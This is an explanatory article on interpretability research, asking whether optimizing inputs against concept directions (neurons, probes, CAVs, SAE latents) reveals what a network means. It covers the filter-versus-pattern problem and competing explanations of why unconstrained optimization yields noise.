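# Can optimizing inputs against a concept direction reveal what the model means by it?

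## What does it mean to optimize an input against a concept direction?

Input optimization is a technique for studying a trained neural network by changing its input while leaving the network itself unchanged. For example, a program might start with an image of random noise and alter every pixel slightly to increase a chosen quantity inside the network, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. The finished image is a clue to what the quantity responds to. Many papers call this technique activation maximization. It is usually called feature visualization when the aim is a picture that a person can interpret.

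The quantity being optimized may be the output of a single artificial neuron, or how far the network's internal state lies along a "direction" that researchers think stands for a concept, such as stripes, dogs or truthfulness. In the second case, researchers hope the optimized input will show what the model means by the concept.

### Activations, units and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are that layer's activation. Each number comes from one neuron, so the activation of a layer with 2,000 neurons is a vector, or point, in a space with 2,000 dimensions. Image networks often run the same detector at every position in the picture, and the neurons that share a detector form a channel. "Unit" means either a neuron or a channel.

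A unit is one axis of this space, but a researcher can pick any other direction by choosing a vector v with a weight for every neuron. The direction's score on an input is the dot product v·h, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of the activation h. This score measures how far h extends along v. If v has a 1 for one neuron and 0 everywhere else, the score is that neuron's value, so a single neuron is the simplest case of a direction. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats neurons and combinations of neurons alike as directions. For instance, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a direction whose optimized image was a black-and-white mosaic.

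The idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space is called the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists the kinds of concept that researchers have applied it to, including sentiment, language identity, truthfulness and political ideology. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates the hypothesis into several claims: that a simple classifier can read the concept off the activation, that adding the direction to the activation (called steering) changes the output accordingly, and that the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. One of these claims could hold for a particular vector while another fails.

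Besides the units themselves, directions come from two main sources. The first is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to detect a labelled concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) recorded a model's activations for pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and for random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the vector perpendicular to it is the concept activation vector (CAV). A CAV can separate the two sets well by tracking something that merely accompanies the concept.

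The other source of concept directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the model's activations using only a few active parts, called latents, at once. Each latent has its own direction, and a person has to work out afterwards what it stands for. *SALVE* (2025) extended input optimization from neurons to SAE latents to help with this, optimizing an image from random noise for each latent of interest.

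Researchers disagree about which of these is the natural unit to study. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, and suggested on such evidence that neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units. Much of the field then moved to learned directions, but recent work has strengthened the case for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, meaning that an account of what a language model computes needs comparably few of them to be active. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in one language model (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function, and argued that the field had misread the cat-and-car neuron. However, *LLMs are not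 already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported that the number of neurons a model needs per word fragment grows with the model's size, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. The dispute affects which v to choose, but the optimization runs the same way for any v.

### The objective and the loop

Write h(x) for the activation that input x produces at the chosen layer. The score is then a function of the input, f(x) = v·h(x), and the method looks for

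x* = argmax f(x),

the input x for which f is largest. Training a network uses similar machinery, but as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out, the roles change places: the network's weights stay frozen and the input moves. Each round of the loop has three steps.

1. Forward pass: run the network on the current x and compute the score.
2. Gradient: compute, for every number in the input, how fast the score would change if that number rose a little.
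3. Update: move x a small distance in the direction of the gradient, and start again.

This optimization can be done by hand for a toy network with two inputs and one layer of two units. The layer computes h = ReLU(Wx), where W = [[1, 0], [1, −1]] and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Before ReLU, the first unit equals the first input, and the second unit equals the first input minus the second. Let the direction be v = (0.6, 0.8) and the starting input be x = (0.5, 0.2).

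The forward pass gives h = (0.5, 0.3) and a score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. Raising the first input raises both units equally, so the score changes at a rate of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Raising the second input lowers only the second unit, so the score changes at a rate of −0.8. The gradient is (1.4, −0.8). With a step size of 0.1, the new input is (0.5 + 0.14, 0.2 − 0.08) = (0.64, 0.12). Its activation is (0.64, 0.52) and its score is 0.80.

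Another step brings the score to 1.06, and in this small network further steps can keep raising it indefinitely, so any real use of the method needs some limit on x. If the two inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, the best input is (1, 0), with a score of 1.4. One can also fix the overall size of x or change the objective. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) divides the score by the length of the activation, so the result depends on how closely the activation points along v, regardless of its length.

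The toy network also shows that the gradient gives only local information. If the loop starts from (0.2, 0.5) instead, the second unit is at zero and a small change to either input leaves it there, so the gradient is (0.6, 0). At first the loop climbs through the first unit alone, and the second unit contributes only once the first input exceeds the second. A deep network has many thousands of units that switch on and off like this, so different starting points can lead to different peaks, and there is no guarantee that a given peak is the highest.

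On images, the basic optimization loop tends to produce noise, so most working versions add a prior, which is a constraint or penalty that keeps the input close to realistic ones. Text is harder to optimize because words are discrete, so one word can't be changed into another in small steps. It is also useful to optimize for the opposite direction, −v, because the result can be hard to guess from the result for v. For example, the textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows a neuron in an image classifier whose activation goes up for wheels and down for something with eyes.

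### From 2009 to 2017

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method and the term "activation maximization" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They first considered finding the real inputs that excite a unit most, but saw that it was unclear how many inputs to keep, what those inputs had in common, and which part of each mattered. They argued that the search need not be limited to existing inputs. They fixed the norm of x and ran gradient ascent from nine random starts per unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This no longer held on 20 × 20-pixel patches, and they doubted that a simple picture could describe a unit on larger images. They compared the approach and its limits to the way neuroscientists study single cells in the brain.

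Larger images followed within a few years, and the best-known early ones date from 2015. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted it towards what an image classifier would label "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They also took an existing picture and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recall that the code, released as DeepDream, "grew into a small art movement" while the research continued. That research led to the 2017 article by Olah and colleagues, which presented optimized images for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and made the method a standard tool.

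In the same month, Kim and colleagues optimized images against CAVs, which are directions a person defines with examples, instead of against a unit. The images for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies looked like their concepts, and Kim and colleagues took this as visual confirmation that the vectors were right.

### Three things "means" could be

That last inference depends on what "means" is taken to mean. Suppose a researcher says that a direction means "dog". This could mean that, among the pictures the network normally receives, dogs are what raise the score. It could mean that dog-like patterns raise the score more than anything else one could feed to the network. Or it could mean that when the score is high, the later layers do something dog-related with it, such as raising the outputs for dog breeds.

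Input optimization directly answers only the question about possible inputs. Suppose that in every ordinary input to the toy network, the second number is larger than the first. The second unit is then always at zero, and the score on these inputs depends only on the first number. Optimization still returns (1, 0), where the second unit supplies 0.8 of the total score of 1.4. This correctly shows what could drive the direction, but more than half of the score comes from a unit that is never active on ordinary inputs. Using the optimized input to explain ordinary ones assumes that the same patterns are at work in both, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

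An optimized image is even weaker evidence of how the network uses the direction. Computing f(x) involves only the layers up to h, so the loop would return exactly the same image if the weights in all the later layers were replaced with random numbers. Any conclusion about the network's behaviour drawn from the image is therefore a guess, based on the expectation that a network uses what it detects the way a person would.

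That expectation sometimes fails. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. The inputs that excite it would look unrelated in a list, even though its effect on the output is consistent.

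Kim and colleagues built a direct test of whether a model uses a concept direction. Like input optimization, the test relies on a gradient, but it measures how an output (the evidence for "zebra", say) changes when the activation moves slightly along v, rather than how the score changes with the input. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the change is positive. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried this with a dog direction in a standard image classifier, moving along it raised the dog-breed outputs about 70% of the time, against roughly half for most other classes. So the direction has some dog-related use, though a much looser one than the word "dog" might suggest.

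*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that, in language models, what a direction predicts and what steering along it does both depend on how the researcher's labels correspond to the distribution of the model's probable answers. If so, the concept depends partly on the labels, and no input, optimized or real, can reveal it on its own.

### The case for the method

Olah and colleagues prefer optimization to searching a dataset for the inputs with the highest scores (the top dataset examples) because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the ...". *Learned Features* gives an example. If the photographs that most activate a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, we can't tell from them whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. If we instead optimize an image starting from noise, a ball appears only if ball-like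 pixels raise the score.

The best early example comes from *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for a classifier's "dumbbell" output and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The arms must have come from the network, because the only prior concerned general image statistics, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels, and contained no information about arms. Photographs of weightlifters would not have shown this, since they contain arms whatever the network has learned. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. I would count the result as evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score, but it doesn't show how much the arm matters in any given photograph.

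Optimization can also find stronger inputs than a dataset contains. A dataset holds only what someone collected, and its strongest input may be far weaker than the strongest possible one. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of a language model's neurons. Text written from those descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (word fragments). They did not use gradients, but the result supports the point that even a large dataset can miss the strongest inputs. Searching a large dataset for every unit also takes a lot of computation, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists needing less computation among the advantages of optimization. Olah and colleagues add that optimization is flexible, since one can optimize for two neurons at once,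 or follow a feature as it develops during training, without needing photographs that happen to fit.

They also acknowledged that a dataset offers varied examples at every level of the score, whereas optimization usually yields a single extreme one. For one GoogLeNet neuron, the optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. When they optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. Real photographs broadly confirmed the new reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

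## Does a high probe score mean that the concept is present?

On inputs like those in its training set, a good probe scores high mainly when the concept is present. Input optimization moves away from such inputs to increase the activations along the probe's direction. The resulting high score may not mean that the concept is present, because the direction that best detects a concept in the activations often differs from the direction in which the concept shifts them.

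### Filters and patterns

Suppose a layer has two units. Let s be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Let n be something unrelated that varies from picture to picture, such as how much brighter than average the background is. On ordinary pictures the activations are

a1 = s + n,
a2 = n.

The first unit alone doesn't reliably measure the concept, because a bright background raises it too. The second unit measures only the background, so a probe can use it to subtract the background's effect. With weights (1, −1), the score is a1 − a2 = s, which is exactly right for every ordinary picture. But adding the concept to a picture changes the activation by (1, 0), raising the first unit and leaving the second unchanged.

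The two equations describe ordinary pictures, but an optimized picture doesn't have to satisfy them. If the optimizer reaches the activation (3, −2), the score is 3 + 2 = 5, although no ordinary picture can score more than 1. Two of those five points come from pushing down a unit that has nothing to do with the concept, so someone who studied the image to learn about the concept would partly be looking at a very dark background.

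Brain researchers ran into the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the measurements a pattern. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). They mention a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates to decide where to remove tissue. A filter could mislead the surgeon badly because it can put a large weight on a sensor that records only noise.

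One can compute the pattern from the filter. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this by multiplying the filter w by the covariance matrix Σ of the measurements and dividing by the variance of the target. Suppose the concept is present in half of the pictures, so that s has variance 1/4, and n varies independently with variance σ². Then

Σ = [[1/4 + σ², σ²], [σ², σ²]],

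and Σw = (1/4, 0). Dividing by 1/4 gives (1, 0), whatever the value of σ².

With yes-or-no labels, a simpler method is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed this difference of means as a better concept activation vector for image classifiers. They also showed that an ordinary probe depends heavily on the scale of each unit. If the first unit in the example were 1,000 times larger, the probe that recovers s would be (0.001, −1), which points almost entirely along the unrelated unit.

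### Which direction is closer to the truth?

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector using concepts whose true direction they could measure. They stamped a date on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. They then found the true direction for each picture by comparing its activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one classifier, VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the probe was, but the probe was better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

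The first half of that result partly follows from how the "true direction" is defined, as a difference between activations with and without the concept. A second experiment is more convincing. Pahde and colleagues retrained the skin-cancer classifiers with a penalty for sensitivity to the chosen direction, to stop them from relying on the timestamp. Before retraining, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the evidence that an attribution method traced to pixels in VGG16. Retraining with directions from four kinds of probe reduced this only to between 54% and 60%, while using the difference of means reduced it to 26%. In the other two architectures, however, no vector made much difference.

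They also looked at which neurons had the largest weights in each vector. For the timestamp, the probe gave large weights to several neurons that responded to other things, whereas the difference of means relied on neurons that responded to the timestamp. An image optimized against the probe would probably contain some of those other things.

The difference of means also has a weakness, which is that it includes whatever else differs between the two sets of examples. If the background is brighter by 1, on average, in the pictures that contain the concept, the difference of means is (2, 1), which mixes the background into the concept. The probe (1, −1) still recovers s perfectly. Pahde and colleagues still recommend ordinary probes for detecting whether a concept is present.

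### Dot product or angle?

The optimizer also needs an objective. The dot product rewards a large activation, while the cosine measures only the angle between the activation and the chosen direction. The table shows the results of applying both objectives to both directions in the two-unit example.

| The optimizer maximizes | Best ordinary picture | Score of (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the probe (1, −1) | Concept present, any background; score 1 | 5 |
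| Dot product with the pattern (1, 0) | Concept present, brightest available background; score 1 + n | 3 |
| Cosine with the probe | Concept present, n = −0.5; score 1 | 0.98 |
| Cosine with the pattern | Concept present, n = 0; score 1 | 0.83 |

The dot product grows with the size of the activation. The activation (30, −20) would score 50 on the probe, ten times as much as (3, −2), but its cosine would still be 0.98. Using the cosine doesn't correct a badly chosen direction, though. The cosine with the probe is highest for a background darker than average, because the probe itself points that way. The dot product with the pattern is also unreliable, since a bright enough background raises it even when the concept is absent. Only the cosine with the pattern is highest for the concept on an average background, which is the picture a person would want to see.

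However, the cosine ignores the strength of an activation. An activation of (0.01, 0) has a perfect cosine with the pattern, though it contains only a hundredth of the concept. In a real layer, a perfect cosine with a single neuron would require every other neuron to be at zero. A photograph of a dog in a park activates many neurons, so it could have a low cosine with a "dog" direction even if the dog is obvious. The cosine is therefore suited to finding what a direction represents in isolation, while the dot product is suited to finding what produces the highest score.

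### What has the probe learned?

In the two-unit example, the probe at least reads out the right concept. A probe trained on real labels may instead detect something that only correlates with the concept. If every picture labelled "snake" shows scales, a probe can do well by detecting scales, and an image optimized against it may show scales but no snake.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for such substitutions by tracing probes back to the network's training pictures. They trained 20 copies of an image classifier, fitted a snake probe to a hidden layer of each, and estimated how much each training picture had contributed to the probe's predictions. In an early layer, the most influential pictures showed textures common in snakes, and in deeper layers they showed whole snakes. But when Konz and colleagues limited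 the probe to a few non-zero weights, almost all the pictures at either extreme of influence had a honeycomb texture that resembled snake scales. These sparse probes were less accurate, so they may have been relying on the texture because they couldn't combine enough other cues.

Konz and colleagues then removed the 10,000 most influential pictures, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones, which the researchers took as evidence that a network learns a concept from many examples and doesn't depend on a special few. Alternatively, the probe could have assembled "snake" from textures that the network had learned elsewhere, since the snake pictures used to train the probe itself were not removed. The researchers raised a similar doubt about their other concept, a border between finely detailed and smooth regions, because a probe might do well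 on it simply by detecting boundaries.

A probe can also learn a concept that the network doesn't represent. Kim and colleagues flatten a whole layer into one vector, so a layer with 512 channels and 14 × 14 positions gives 100,352 numbers per picture. For some concepts they used only 30 pictures. With so many dimensions and so few examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate two arbitrary sets of pictures. Kim and colleagues note that even a random set of pictures produces a CAV. Good performance on the training pictures is therefore very little evidence that the network represents the concept, and the probe has to work on pictures it hasn't been trained on.

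Even high accuracy on unseen data can be misleading. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and training a probe on a language model's representations to predict it. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On parts of speech, a linear probe did about as well as a small neural network, but the neural network was much better at memorizing random labels, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was weaker evidence about the language model.

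Linear probes do better on this test, but they can still add up many weak cues. The resulting direction may be one that the network never uses as a unit, and an image optimized against it would probably be a collage of the cues. A good score on a control task doesn't rule out a correlated feature either, because a probe that detects scales is still detecting something the network represents. Catching this requires test data in which the cue appears without the concept, or the concept without the cue. The choice of training data also matters. When Konz and colleagues first tried concept pictures from a different collection, the probes generalized poorly to arbitrary pictures from ImageNet, the dataset used to train their classifiers. Deception probes may also generalize poorly to new data. Board games allow a more reliable check because a program can compute the true state of the board for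 every position.

### The images optimized against CAVs

Kim and colleagues made their optimized images at every layer of GoogLeNet, starting from a random image each time. They judged the images only by eye, and found that those for corgis, huskies and knitted texture resembled the concepts.

This shows that patterns resembling the concept can drive the score. A CAV made from random pictures might well have failed the same test, but Kim and colleagues did not report how often such CAVs fail. People are good at finding shapes in textured images, especially when they know what to look for. A stricter test would mix images optimized against real CAVs with images optimized against random directions, and ask people who don't know which is which to name the concept.

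Sorting real pictures, however, showed that a CAV can also encode things that tend to accompany its concept in photographs. Kim and colleagues trained one CAV on pictures of CEOs and ranked photographs of stripes by their cosine similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties. A CAV for female models ranked neckties worn by women highest. One remedy they propose is to choose the comparison pictures more carefully. To get a vector for stripes, for instance, they train the classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, so that what these textures have in common no longer helps it.

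"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" guards against spurious results in TCAV, its test of whether a model uses a concept. It retrains the concept activation vector (CAV), typically 500 times, each time against a different batch of random pictures, and discards the CAV unless the test scores differ consistently from the 0.5 expected by chance. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognizing zebras. It would not remove suits from a CEO vector, because only the random pictures change between runs and the suits would be in the CEO pictures every time.

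A famous optimized image of a dumbbell has an arm attached, which suggested that arms matter to the model's dumbbell output. The same test, run on real photographs of dumbbells, independently supported this hypothesis. Using 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell output than the other concepts they tried.

They also tried the test on a case where they had a good idea of the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto training pictures and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it had relied on them. The networks relied mostly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. The scores for "picture" and "caption" CAVs closely matched both results. So a CAV can be good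 enough to measure what a network uses, though this is little evidence of whether an image optimized against the CAV would be readable.

### Neurons and SAE latents as targets

A latent from a sparse autoencoder avoids the problem of labels, but the distinction between filter and pattern still applies. The latent's encoder vector determines its value for a given activation, and its decoder vector is what the latent adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. In the two-unit example, a latent that tracked the concept would have the encoder (1, −1) and the decoder (1, 0). An optimizer that raises the latent's value moves along the encoder vector, so it can lower the unrelated unit, as it did with the probe. Steering with a latent normally uses the decoder, so an optimized input and a steering experiment on the same latent can involve two different directions.

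A single neuron requires no labels or extra training, and the network certainly computes it. The usual objection is that neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that they are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. If so, an optimized input might show only one part of the mixture.

Late in 2026 several studies weakened this objection. Cammarata estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that many apparent mixtures come from neurons extending what they already detect. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1, the classifier behind much of the early evidence for mixed neurons, with ordinary improvements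 to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret before the changes, and 99–100% were afterward.

Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the optimized images of cats and of car bodies were accurate but did not reveal the shared shape. The same article quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata calls his idea a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation is included.

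Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron contributes to a language model's output and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These findings help explain what a neuron does, but they are less helpful for input optimization, which looks for inputs that activate the neuron. For example, their "John" neuron has two unrelated triggers, and one optimized prompt could easily reveal only one of them.

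Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a Qwen model exert most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range of values. The stronger the activation, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe the neuron. This supports looking at high scores and optimizing in both directions, since strongly negative activations matter too. But they measured this influence on text that the model might ordinarily process, and an optimizer can produce much more extreme activations than that text does.

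Even a clear understanding of one neuron explains little of what a model is doing. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model's specialized subnetworks, called experts, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models, the largest Gemma 3 model still needed 21.5% of its neurons for each word fragment. A concept such as deception may have no neuron of its own, in which case the only available target is a combination of neurons.

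Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained directions in a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The classifiers' advantage in detection would make sense if their extra weights cancel noise. An optimizer can exploit those same weights, so the most accurate detector of a concept may be a poor target when optimizing an image or prompt to show what the concept is.

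## Why does unrestrained optimization produce noise instead of a picture?

When the optimization loop can change every pixel freely, it usually produces noise. The score climbs very high, but the image fills with what *Feature Visualization* calls "nonsensical high-frequency patterns", in which colours change sharply from one pixel to the next. This happens even when the step size is carefully chosen. A long enough run also shows some of what a neuron detects, but noise still dominates the image.

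Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that optimizing for concept activation vectors often produced similar artifacts, even though they maximized cosine similarity, which doesn't reward large activations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, still treats this noise as the main failure its penalties must address.

The noisy images resemble adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong answer. Attackers find these alterations by following a gradient, as input optimization does. But input optimization often starts from noise instead of a real picture, and it doesn't limit how far the image can change. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from attacks, so it applies to optimized images only indirectly.

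### Small changes and grids

One cause is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the gradient has an average size of 0.01 per value, and the optimizer moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. Each value then moves by less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The average change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together the changes add about 15.

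Random noise of the same strength would typically change the score by only about 0.04, because most of its effects cancel out. A network can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still respond enormously to a pattern no stronger than the grain. (The calculation treats the gradient as constant, which is only an approximation in a real network.)

These tiny changes look like noise because the gradient varies unevenly across the image. This is partly due to the way many image networks shrink a picture as it passes through them. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the picture, and a strided one skips some positions. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under the filter twice, but pixel 4 only once. If all the filter's weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large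 at pixels 3 and 5 as at pixel 4. In two dimensions the difference can be fourfold, and the gradient forms a grid.

Pooling layers have a similar effect. Those that keep only the largest value in each block send the whole gradient to that value's position. Each such layer adds its own pattern, so the problem tends to get worse for directions deep in the network. *Feature Visualization* describes these layers as an important part of the explanation, though its authors say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

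The grids can't fully explain the noise, because networks with the same kinds of layers give recognizable images after a different kind of training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, also saw checkerboards when they used the AlexNet network to repaint pictures in the style of other pictures, but the repainting worked. So a network can produce grids without the rest of the image turning into noise.

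### Patterns that people don't see

The noise may also contain real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict what is in them, and that classifiers learn these patterns because they help classify images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst possible small change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. For example, suppose a fine texture measures +0.02 in most photographs of dogs and −0.02 in most others. It predicts the label well, but an attacker can reverse it with a change of 0.04,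 which nobody would notice.

To test whether classifiers learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every picture in the new training set looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

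When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained information about the real classes, though they might also have contained faint traces of visible features. Goh examined this in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), and Ilyas and colleagues accept that it accounts for some of the accuracy. In their second version, they always moved a class to the same wrong label, so a classifier relying on visible features would give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

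Non-robust features occur in biomedical images as well as everyday photographs, as the title of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) indicates. They generally look like noise when researchers isolate them.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, removing the noise from an optimized image can make it a less accurate explanation of the model. They argue that methods that force an explanation to look natural "actually hide features" that are predictive for the model. In their view, no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

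### Overlapping directions

The competing explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than its layer has dimensions. The directions for these concepts can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap. If concept i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the score for concept j (taking each direction to have length 1) is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other concept i.

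The first term is the contribution of the concept itself, and the sum is interference from other concepts. Suppose 100 other concepts each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. Activating each at a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the dog score, as much as activating "dog" itself at full strength. An ordinary picture activates few concepts at once, so the interference stays small, but an optimizer can activate all 100 together. The image would then contain faint traces of 100 unrelated things, which might well look like noise.

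In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition.

They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a stand-in. A strong attack raised the average number of active SAE latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if the attack worked by activating many features at once. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128.

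Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on their toy networks from the overlaps between features. The attacks that gradient ascent found closely matched the prediction, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

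They also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between classes. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. So overlap between classes explains these attacks well when the layer has too few dimensions for the classes, but much less well when it has enough. Interference in earlier layers and non-robust features could each account for some of the rest.

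Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function doesn't rule out this kind of overlap. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using a 512-dimensional final layer, so the class directions can't all be perpendicular.

### Features or interference?

Whether to remove the noise from an optimized image depends on which explanation is right. If the noise consists of real features of the data, it is part of what the model means by "dog", and removing it leaves out part of that meaning. If the noise is interference, the model responds to it only because of how it stores its concepts, and removing it makes the image more accurate.

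Two networks trained separately on the same kind of photographs should learn many of the same features, so a pattern made of real features should affect both. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks rarely carry over from one network to another. He searched for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others still gave the right answer. These attacks fooled the first classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary attacks fooled the newly trained one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his attacks, the classifier trained on the relabelled images was right on only 2.5% of normal photographs.

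Nakkiran also built a case with no hidden features. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little random noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could have labeled these pictures correctly even after very large changes, but the network he trained memorized the wrong labels and became so sensitive that changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed almost all its answers. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from features, and that fixing the "bugs" would not remove those.

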